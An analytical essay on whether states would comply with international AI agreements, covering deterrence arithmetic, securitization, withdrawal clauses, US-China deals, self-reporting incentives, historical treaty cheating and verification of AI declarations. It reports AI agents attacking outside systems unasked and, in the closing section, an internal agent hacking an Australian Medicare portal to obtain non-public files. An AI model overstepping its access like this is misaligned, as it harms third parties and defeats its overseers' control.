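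A lasting lead would undermine punishment as a deterrent. In the tariff model, a cheater loses *C* − *N* in each period of punishment, where *C* is its payoff under mutual compliance and *N* is its payoff under punishment. If an AI cheater keeps an advantage worth *k* in every later period, it loses only *C* − *N* − *k*. Once *k* is as large as *C* − *N*, punishment cannot deter cheating, however long the punishment lasts.

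There are good reasons to doubt the extrapolation. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), technology writer Ramez Naam compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, projections from benchmark trends were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR also found weaknesses in judgement in its own tests. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If research depends heavily on choosing good questions, that weakness could slow any feedback loop.

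A lead in models may also be worth less than its holder expects. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. Nobody has given a convincing general answer, though an advantage in cyberattack might depend less on industry than an advantage in conventional war.

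Compliance, however, depends more on what governments believe than on who is right. Lawfare, a legal and security publication that regards the race as misguided, writes that participants think whoever wins will "rule the world". A government that believes this will estimate *G* as very high, even if the lead turns out to be worth little.

### Shared harm and the fear of one's own systems

The gain of 100 in the costly example is a net figure. Suppose it is a private benefit of 120 minus 20 for the harm that the cheater expects its breach to do to itself. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI system could fall on others. Amodei's second reason for slowing down is an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds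 of billions of dollars in damage. A country that suffered a tenth of that damage could still keep the whole benefit of moving faster.

But leaders may also fear losing control of their own systems. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, treats loss of control as a risk that the United States and China share. If the government in the example came to expect harm to itself of 60 instead of 20, its net gain would fall from 100 to 60. It would then have more reason of its own to comply, and an expected loss of 65 would be enough to deter it, without more inspectors or a heavier penalty.

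The evidence that leaders feel this fear is mixed. At their September 2026 summit, Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, while Donald Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it threatens humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Their governments still agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). ABC News reported that China's state security minister has also warned about AI, but mainly about how hostile forces might use it, which is a reason for a government to restrain others' AI and perhaps to build more of its own.

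The same difficulty applies to accidents. A government that fears an accident in a rival's laboratory has a reason to want a treaty, but complying removes only the danger from its own laboratories. If it expects the rival to cheat, or thinks its own engineers are more careful, it may still race. Amodei wants to slow the frontier, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. So fear of accidents reliably lowers *G* only when a government believes its own system could fail.

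### A yearly review when AI changes tenfold

Detection "in time to matter" is a demanding standard when a technology moves as fast as AI does. METR tracks progress by time horizon, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated in November 2026 that the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold between yearly reviews (12 / 3.6, or 3.3, doublings) and about a hundredfold over the two years that the Council of Europe convention allows for a first report.

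The trend seems fairly robust. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent under every variation tried, although the horizons themselves were less certain. A 10 percent error in the doubling time would put the yearly change between roughly eightfold and thirteenfold. It is less clear what a tenfold change means. A model that can do tasks ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as dangerous, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps.

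Infrequent reviews can make *p* very low even if inspectors never miss anything. Suppose a flawless review takes place once a year, but discovery helps only in the first three months after a breach. If the breach starts on a random date, the chance of a review in those three months is 0.25. The expected loss in the costly example is then 32.5, against a gain of 100. A cheater who knew the timetable would start the day after a review, and *p* would be zero. Flawless reviews every three months would catch every breach in time.

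Delay also weakens penalties. A total loss of 130 exceeds a gain of 100, but it is too small if the lead is worth 150 by the time the other parties agree to act. Taking the gain away would be difficult, since a developer can copy a trained model and its staff will remember what they learned. By then, a cheater with better AI may depend less on its partners' technology, which reduces *L* too.

These problems favour continuous oversight. Amodei proposes that evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-like access, as supervisors do in some banks, and reports that Anthropic has begun working with them. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* claims that on-site inspectors with digital records to check could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. But the redactions in METR's assessment show that access alone is not enough, so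 a treaty would also have to let evaluators tell the other parties what they find.

Baker and colleagues are more cautious about what is possible today. They describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three use features of AI chips or devices attached to the chips, and countries could probably circumvent these until researchers solve several technical problems. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, and could start sooner.

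Suppose each layer had a 30 percent chance of catching a breach in time. If the layers worked independently, the three existing ones would give a *p* of 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, and all six would give about 0.88. In the costly example, complying is the better choice only when *p* is above 0.77, so the existing layers would fall short and the full set would be enough. But this calculation overstates how much the three human layers add, because a government that can silence whistleblowers can probably coach employees for interviews too.

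### Rating the four obligations

AI poses several compliance problems, and the test result differs for each of the four sample obligations. The table rates them from benign to malign.

| Obligation | Gain from cheating | Term most likely to fail | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting serious incidents | Usually small: less embarrassment, fewer secrets revealed | *p*, because outsiders may never hear of an incident | Mostly benign |
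| Licensing and testing developers | Small for routine tests, large if a test would stop a leading model | *p*, because a lax test can look like an honest pass | Mixed |
| Accounting for AI chips | Small by itself, large if hidden chips make it possible to exceed a limit | *L*, for countries already under export controls | Mixed, but malign alongside a limit |
| Keeping to a development limit | Very large, for a few countries | *A*, then *R* | Malign |

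Incident reporting rates best because each side benefits from early warning of the other's accidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two governments have agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents without a treaty requiring it. Such a channel will probably work better for a runaway commercial system than for a failure inside a military programme, where a report would reveal what the programme can do.

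Governments have also accepted some testing without outside pressure. China already requires developers to register and test models, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, says this has not dramatically slowed innovation. The voluntary American accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Neither example shows what a government would do if an honest test kept its leading company off the market while foreign competitors carried on.

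For chips, the rating depends on what else the treaty contains. A country that wants a register only to help its customs service catch smugglers gains little by falsifying it. If the treaty also limits frontier development, a hidden stock of chips is what a cheater needs most, so a country tempted to break the limit has a strong reason to falsify the register too. A drafter who wants honest registers early on may do better to set them up before negotiating a limit.

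The limit itself fails the test on the illustrative numbers, and on any numbers that give a lead great strategic value. That could change if leaders believed their own systems might escape control, or if the rule were less restrictive. Amodei proposes speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement but let companies keep improving their models at a slower rate. A government has less to gain by breaking a speed limit than by breaking a ban, but inspectors would have to measure how fast capabilities were advancing as well as check for forbidden training runs.

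## What changes when states treat AI as a security matter

A government that believes its survival is at stake may value cheating so highly that no penalty in the cost test can deter it. It may also remove the subject from the treaty, so that the treaty's rules no longer apply to it.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account of this shift in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They call it securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival to move it out of ordinary politics and make exceptional measures seem justified. They study how people come to treat an issue as a threat, without trying to settle whether the threat is real.

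In securitization theory, turning an issue into a security matter has four parts. Someone with authority, usually a political leader or senior official, declares a threat. The speaker names something that must survive, such as the state, the economy or a national culture. An audience then has to accept the claim, and until it does, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move". If the audience accepts it, the speaker can take steps that people would otherwise resist, such as secrecy, emergency spending or breaking a rule.

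American chip policy fits this pattern fairly well. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The speaker is a cabinet member, the thing to protect is the United States, and the audience includes Congress and the officials who write export rules. The same week, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent.

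Buzan and colleagues argue that when a threat persists, the response can become an institution that nobody has to justify again, as with the dikes in the Netherlands. By this argument, export controls could still count as exceptional even if they are now routine.

The main criticism of the theory concerns the audience. Thierry Balzacq argued in *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005) that the theory treats security too much as a form of words and pays too little attention to who is listening and in what circumstances. Wæver had defined the audience as whoever must be convinced for the move to succeed, but this is nearly circular, because the audience can be identified only after the move has worked. Paul Roe (2008) offered a more usable account in a study of Britain's decision to invade Iraq. He separated the formal support of Parliament, which the government needed, from the moral support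 of the public, which helped but was not essential.

Roe's distinction matters for a treaty. Polls may show that voters favour limits on AI, but the claim that AI is too important to leave under international rules has a much smaller formal audience, perhaps a defence ministry, a few legislators and a head of government.

### Three ways around the rules

Governments can exclude security matters from an agreement before anyone signs it. The 1944 Chicago Convention, which governs civil aviation, excludes aircraft used in military, customs and police services. States need only have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they make rules for these excluded aircraft. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act similarly excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company does the work. The Council of Europe's AI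 convention also excludes national defence.

A military exemption works tolerably well in aviation because a fighter looks nothing like an airliner and rarely does the same job. But a bank and an army can use the same underlying AI model. The EU's AI Act limits its exemption to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a system that also has civilian uses is covered. A model that a defence laboratory trains and never sells would still be exempt, and if an agreement limited AI development, other governments would worry about that model most.

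A treaty can also include an exception that each state applies for itself. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a party take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. The United States has long held that the words "it considers" leave the judgement to the state alone. A World Trade Organization panel disagreed in 2019, in a dispute over Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian transit traffic. It ruled that panels could check whether an emergency existed and whether the state was acting in good faith, although it found for Russia.

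The ruling had limited effect on the United States. In December 2022, WTO panels rejected its security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. Washington refused to remove the tariffs and appealed to the Appellate Body, which had stopped working because Washington had blocked new appointments. When China challenged American chip controls the same month, US officials replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security. Downs and colleagues cite this trade regime as an example of enforcement growing stronger as rules grow deeper, but its enforcement was weakest against a powerful member that invoked security.

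States can also weaken an agreement less conspicuously, by classifying information. GATT Article XXI lets a party withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests, so a state can stay in the agreement while reviewers lose the data they need. The EU's AI Act has a milder version, in which police and border agencies register high-risk systems in a non-public section of the EU database.

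States can keep military uses secret and still give reviewers some information. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard safeguards agreement, a state may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as a submarine reactor. The agency may not demand classified knowledge of that use, but the state must keep it informed of the total quantity and composition of the material. An AI chip register could follow the same rule, with a government declaring how many chips its armed forces hold but not what they run on them. The other parties would then know how many chips had undisclosed uses, which would be useful if the number were small but alarming if it were large.

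### Leaving altogether

Withdrawal is the most open route. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys how eight existing arrangements handle it, counting the ozone convention and its Montreal Protocol as one.

| Agreement | Notice required | Must a party cite extraordinary events? | Has a party left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | No | Japan, which ended the treaty |
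| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 3 months | Yes | North Korea, though many parties dispute it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | Yes | United States, 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Yes | No |
| START | 6 months | Yes | No |
| Ozone convention and protocol | 1 year | No | No |
| Paris Agreement | 1 year | No | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | Yes | No |

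Finke gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X sets it at three. None of the eight has a test for whether it has served its purpose and can end. They deal mainly with a party that wants to leave early.

In arms treaties, a party that withdraws typically has to declare that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". This makes a claimed threat to the state's security the legal ground for leaving, and no court decides whether the claim is true. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, President George W. Bush cited the threat of missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 1993, suspended the announcement a day before it took effect, and revived it in 2003, claiming that only one day of the notice period remained.

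Finke considers how a withdrawal clause should work in a treaty that caps the computing power used in training. He assumes that NATO members and China have signed, that some less capable states have not, and that the parties cannot shut down one another's data centres. In his scenario, a non-signatory has bought enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre. A party that wants to stay ahead must be out of the treaty before that data centre is finished. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre will take 12 months to build, but one company completed a frontier facility in about four. Finke therefore proposes four months' notice, which is shorter than most and falls at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

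The proposed treaty would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties failed to agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. Finke includes a right to withdraw mainly because some capable state might stay outside the treaty, and would drop that right if no such state existed.

Leaving out an exit clause might not keep states in a treaty for long. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can generally leave such a treaty only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. But a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also justify leaving, and Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of building more advanced AI could count as one. Governments may also refuse to join a treaty they cannot leave, or break it secretly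 when they feel trapped.

The reasoning for a four-month notice period is clear, but it reflects the interests of the departing state, which wants to leave quickly. The remaining parties want a longer period so that they have time to respond. At METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that AI can complete would slightly more than double during the notice period. Because a cap on training runs does not forbid construction, the departing state could also spend those months building data centres and start training on the day its withdrawal took effect.

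Withdrawal also changes the cost test, because a state that leaves lawfully can't be penalized for a breach. A restriction on trade with non-members would still apply to it. In the earlier example of a rich country under a development limit, the gain from cheating was 100 and the reputational loss was 10. If leaving brought the same gain and the same reputational loss, the country would stay only if it expected to lose more than 90 in trade as a non-member. The gain from leaving would probably be smaller, since rivals would see the country go and could start training too.

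### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two leading AI powers have made agreements despite their rivalry. Their September 2026 summit in Washington produced the incident channel, the dialogue and a plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

The security framing helped to produce the US-China incident channel. American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). But the White House did not say what counts as an incident when it announced the deal. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

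By mid-November the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what the recipient should do. Christopher LaRoche, a contributor to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

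Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In remarks to CNBC carried by AsiaOne, he first said this applied to "any military decisions" and then to the launch of a "major military operation". The first wording would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might cover only the order to begin a campaign. Either version would go further than the 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

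China's official account is vaguer still. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. For now, the military understanding rests on Bessent's description of a conversation. Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, calls it an agreement in the headline but also reports that neither government has explained how it would work.

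The governments announced little else on AI from the November talks. Bessent had expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither Xinhua nor AsiaOne reported such an exchange, a threshold for alerts or a separate session of the dialogue. The action plan that Xinhua mentions covers the whole US-China relationship. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

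A few days before that meeting, the United States and its partners had made a different kind of agreement, the San Francisco Declaration. Under it, the United States and eight other governments will identify technology and infrastructure vulnerable to Chinese interference and coordinate their protection. The other eight are Japan, Australia, Israel, the United Kingdom, South Korea, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026). Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign the following week. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) counts ten original signatories, not nine.

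The declaration creates five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). It belongs to Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains that critics have called non-binding and unfocused, as Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. So it creates no stronger legal obligations than what the United States agreed with China. But it brings together several governments that matter to the chip supply chain and gives them a common list to work on. Those governments could one day help enforce an AI treaty, but China would have reason to doubt that a group formed to guard against it would judge its compliance fairly.

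### Does fear of AI end cooperation or make it urgent?

Buzan and colleagues generally prefer to keep issues out of the security category, because emergency politics closes down debate and bargaining. The early nuclear age partly supports this view. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. Moscow saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. Research that Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* attributes the plan's failure to growing Cold War tension, concern for sovereignty and excessive secrecy.

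The same history also supports the opposite view. The shock of the bomb made governments seriously consider proposals that would normally have looked naive. Finke argues that fear of nuclear war later led states to accept international inspections of their nuclear plants, which they might otherwise have rejected as too costly or intrusive.

How a state responds largely depends on what the speaker says is under threat. If a rival's AI threatens the nation, the natural response is to build faster and share less. If a system that nobody controls threatens humanity, the rival becomes a necessary partner. Buzan and Wæver later used the term macrosecuritization for threats framed on this larger scale. Leaders can use both framings at once. Bessent, for example, wants channels to manage shared risks and an American lead to guard against Chinese models.

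Shared danger may not be enough to make states limit themselves either. One study in Hatz's review finds that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty mostly restricted other states. Similarly, the United States and China might agree to keep dangerous AI from terrorists or smaller powers well before either accepted a limit on itself.

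The 2026 agreements fit this cautious reading. Their alert channel, dialogue and principle about human control leave both countries free to train whatever AI systems they like. Treating AI as a security matter has so far produced crisis management, which each country wants for its own protection. It may be too early to judge, though. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later. But each could detect most of the banned tests from outside the other's territory, and a limit on AI training would lack that advantage.

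### Which tools weaken first

Review is likely to lose force first, because a government can weaken it by classifying the data, without leaving the treaty or announcing anything. Public lists follow, because they depend on reviews and leaders can present a bad rating as an enemy's attack. Such a rating may even help them at home.

Help between rivals is fragile too. Hatz describes research on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. It found that sharing complex safety technology requires close contact and a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests that the United States and China start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. Assistance to a small country that wants to run an incident office should be easier to sustain, as long as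 donors do not make it a test of loyalty.

Governments will keep using trade restrictions longer than the other compliance tools, but restrictions that apply whatever a country does give it no reason to comply. Trade restrictions therefore need a stated condition for lifting them, and the security officials who impose them have to be willing to lift them when that condition is met.

Incident alerts can survive most of these changes, at least for civilian systems. Governments can also keep licensing AI domestically, although they may stop sharing test results with one another. A chip register could survive if states report their military chips only as totals. A development limit is much more vulnerable, because a general military exemption would let a government move a forbidden training run from a company to a defence laboratory. If negotiators cannot avoid an exemption, they could restrict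 it to how armed forces use a model and apply the limit to every training run, military or civilian.

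## Getting honest reports from states with reasons to conceal

Other parties to a treaty can tell when a government withholds data by classifying it, but a false report gives no sign that anything is missing. Most treaties rely on governments to report on themselves. An AI agreement therefore has to give governments reasons to report honestly and include ways to check each report that do not depend on the government that filed it.

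### When it pays to own up

Suppose a party has already broken a rule and is deciding whether to report it. If it owns up, it pays a penalty *S* for certain. If it hides the breach, the others find out with probability *q* and impose a larger penalty *H*, and with probability 1 − *q* nothing happens. Hiding therefore has an expected cost of *q* × *H*, and a party that weighs the two costs will report when

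*S* < *q* × *H*.

Both penalties include anything the party would rather avoid, such as lost trade, an intrusive inspection or a humiliating headline.

Suppose other parties have a 30 percent chance (*q*) of discovering a party's hidden breach, and that the party would lose 50 (*H*) if they did. Its expected loss from hiding it is then 15, so if it would lose 20 (*S*) by admitting the breach, it keeps quiet. The drafters could change its mind by cutting *S* below 15, raising *q* above 0.4, or raising *H* above about 67.

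Cutting *S* is usually the easiest of these, but it can go too far. A party deciding whether to break the rule considers what it would lose by reporting the breach or hiding it, and counts on taking the smaller loss. With *S* at 14, it would lose 14 by reporting, nearly as much as the 15 it would lose by hiding. With a full amnesty it would lose nothing by reporting, so the reports would be honest but the rule would deter nobody. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out the best scheme of this kind for domestic law. They found two advantages in self-reporting: the authority saves the expense of detecting people who come forward, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

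In their model, an authority sets both penalties. Treaty parties have much less control, because newspapers and voters determine part of *S*, and *H* depends on other governments carrying out the punishment. Accidents are easier to handle than breaches. An accident may break no rule, so the parties lose little deterrence by bringing *S* close to zero, for instance by keeping accident reports confidential.

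The condition also assumes that the breach is over. If the party is still gaining from it and would have to stop once the others knew, owning up costs *S* plus the remaining gain, *K*. Hiding costs *H* plus *K*, but only if the others find out. The party then reports when

*S* < *q* × *H* − (1 − *q*) × *K*.

The rich country under a development limit gains 100 from cheating and loses 130 if caught. At a *q* of 0.5, it would own up only if the penalty for confessing were less than 15. Below a *q* of about 0.43, it would not confess even if offered a full amnesty. Leniency can help with past lapses and accidents, but exposing a secret training programme that is going well requires better detection.

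### False returns from the whaling fleets

Members of the International Whaling Commission had to report the number, species, sex, length and location of the whales they caught. The Soviet Union filed false returns for about three decades from 1948. Ivashchenko and Clapham's *Too Much Is Never Enough*, which draws on formerly secret industry reports and interviews with whalers and biologists, estimates that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and left 178,726 of them, a third, out of the returns. In the Antarctic, the Soviet Union reported killing 2,710 humpbacks but killed 48,721. The pressure to catch so many came from Soviet planners, who set high production targets without regard to how many whales were left.

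Before 1972 no independent inspector sailed with the fleets, so *q* was close to zero. The factory ships carried Soviet government inspectors, but their reports stayed secret. The Soviet government opposed an international observer scheme for many years. Many people at the commission knew the Soviet Union was cheating, though probably not on what scale.

The false figures also distorted the commission's rules. Soviet fleets killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales in the North Pacific and reported many of them as males. The commission therefore believed that whalers were taking too many males, and it lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to catch smaller females, although females were in fact the more depleted sex.

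Soviet officials made sure their catch and oil figures agreed. A male sperm whale yields more oil than a female, so recording a small female as a larger male kept the reported catch consistent with the declared oil production. Comparing two sets of figures from the same government did not expose the false records, because the same people could adjust both.

Comparing records from competing fleets revealed more. *What's the catch?* (Ivashchenko and Clapham 2015) compares the true Soviet figures for the North Pacific in 1968 and 1969 with the official Japanese ones. Japan reported that 97.3 percent of the female sperm whales it caught were of legal length, while the true Soviet share was 6.6 percent. In one area in August 1969, two Japanese fleets reported that 454 of the 461 females they caught were of legal length, while the true count for a Soviet fleet there that month was 8 out of 250.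 For the Southern Hemisphere, *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko 2016) found shares of 98.5 percent for Japan and 2.8 percent for the Soviet fleet it studied. It concludes that Japan extensively falsified the lengths it reported.

Nobody could have made this comparison at the time, because the official Soviet returns were false too and the true ones became available only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Both countries gained from lax enforcement, so neither had much reason to expose the other. A useful cross-check needs two record-keepers with different interests, such as a buyer and a seller in different countries. If the exporter and the importer each have to report the same shipment, neither can hide a false entry without the other's help.

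International observers helped when they finally came aboard in 1972. In 1969 Japanese boats had reported catching legal-sized females at 9.1 times the Soviet daily rate, and by 1973 the ratio had fallen to 3.5. But illegal Soviet catches continued even with observers on the ships (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, *Soviet illegal whaling*, 2011). A single observer could not be on deck day and night, and some observers colluded with the crew.

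### Oil discharges and ballast tanks

The rules on oil pollution from tankers show how drafters can regulate conduct that nobody can observe. After delivering its cargo, a tanker used to fill some tanks with seawater as ballast and wash out others, then pump the oily mixture overboard before reaching port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the residue at about 0.4 percent of the cargo, or 400 tons on an average voyage. Amendments agreed in 1969 limited the total discharge to one fifteen-thousandth of a tanker's cargo capacity, or less than 7 tons for a tanker on that average voyage.

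A captain could break this limit far from land, at night, with only the crew as witnesses. A pilot who spotted a slick could seldom tell how much oil was in it or which ship had left it. The main evidence was the ship's record book, which the crew kept.

The later rule required separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could see in port at any time in the ship's life. An owner could evade it only if a shipyard built a ship without the tanks and an insurer covered it. The tanks also kept ballast water from mixing with oil, so ships had much less oily water to dump. Mitchell (1994) describes the rules as preventing most violations, which is more reliable than catching offenders afterwards.

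Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* offers an unusually clean comparison of the two rules, because both applied to the same countries over the same period and shipowners had strong economic reasons to break both. Compliance with the equipment rule was much higher. The ports' new power to detain ships also helped, but they could hardly have used it against a discharge that nobody had seen.

The drawback of an equipment rule is that it regulates a proxy instead of what the parties care about, which is oil in the sea. A tanker with the right tanks can still wash out its cargo tanks illegally, and the parties have to keep checking whether the equipment still limits pollution.

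### CFC-11 in the atmosphere

CFC-11 is an ozone-depleting chemical once common in insulating foam. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006, and the Montreal Protocol required all countries to end it by 2010. But in 2018 Stephen Montzka, an atmospheric scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air had fallen steadily from 2002 to 2012 and only about half as fast after that.

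CFC-11 survives in the atmosphere for about fifty years. Because scientists know roughly how quickly it breaks down, they can work out emissions from its measured concentration. Emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent. Old foam and refrigerators could not easily explain the increase, so Montzka and colleagues inferred that someone was making the chemical again.

Locating the source of the emissions took another year. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan recorded sharp peaks in the chemical when the wind came from certain directions, and researchers led by Matthew Rigby used weather models to trace the air back. In 2019 they attributed at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Meanwhile, investigators from a campaign group had found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using the chemical. Chinese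 authorities stepped up enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the rise.

No national report prompted any of this. The protocol's compliance committee works largely from data that governments submit, and those data showed no sign of a problem. A government can file a false report in good faith, and Beijing may have done so, since private factories could have been breaking Chinese law without its knowledge.

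The measurements worked because the gas drifted across borders to instruments that China did not control. Even so, about five years passed between the rise in emissions and the first published warning, and because other regions had too few stations, part of the increase had no known source. That delay was tolerable because the ozone layer changes slowly, but it would be too long for a limit on AI development.

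### What states and firms could declare about AI

Parties to an AI agreement could declare incidents, chip holdings, training runs and safety test results. Developers in the EU, the United States and China already have to report on their systems' capabilities under various laws and initiatives. The United Nations science brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that such self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

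The table shows how others could check each declaration. It draws on Baker and colleagues and on *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

| Declaration | Checks possible now | Checks still in development |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Accounts from victims and whistleblowers; company logs, if the company opens them | Logs that a developer cannot alter |
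| Chip holdings | Sales records; inspectors counting chips on site | Chips that prove their location remotely |
| Training runs | Interviews with staff; intelligence; satellite images of construction | Monitors on data-centre networks; re-running samples of the work |
| Safety tests | Repeat tests, where the developer gives access | Proof that the tested model is the one in use |

The checks on the left rely on people and physical access. Scher and Thiergart expected most of the others to need years of research. They argue that intrusive inspections can often make up for missing technology, if governments accept them.

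Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. The estimate already assumes that developers would be able to spread training over many small sites and that algorithms would improve quickly, both of which make verification harder, but it depends on governments paying for the work. Their answer on whether AI emergencies could be detected from computing activity was "no" today and "maybe" in five years.

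### The Medicare portal breach

Incident reports have a weakness that has little to do with advanced technology. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it hacked the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files.

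The news reached senior officials three months later, after a series of separate delays:

- **54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach.** The agent got in on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- **29 days before OpenAI told the agency.** On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.
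- **9 days inside the government.** Staff first saw the email in a daily sweep of the inbox on 11 September and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI said in the email that it had found no evidence of the agent accessing patient records or personal information. By 24 September the breach was public, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's account of it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI to*).

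OpenAI reported the breach even though Services Australia started investigating only after the email and might never have found out otherwise. The self-reporting condition does not easily explain this, unless the company expected later exposure to be very damaging. Habit and professional norms among security staff may matter more than the condition implies.

A duty to notify within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the email forward by 26 days, if discovery is dated to 12 August, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before that. To shorten those, the rule would also have to make developers log what their agents do and search the logs on a fixed schedule. The deadline would be of limited use unless the recipient reads the message and knows whom to call, and the US-China incident channel will have the same problem.

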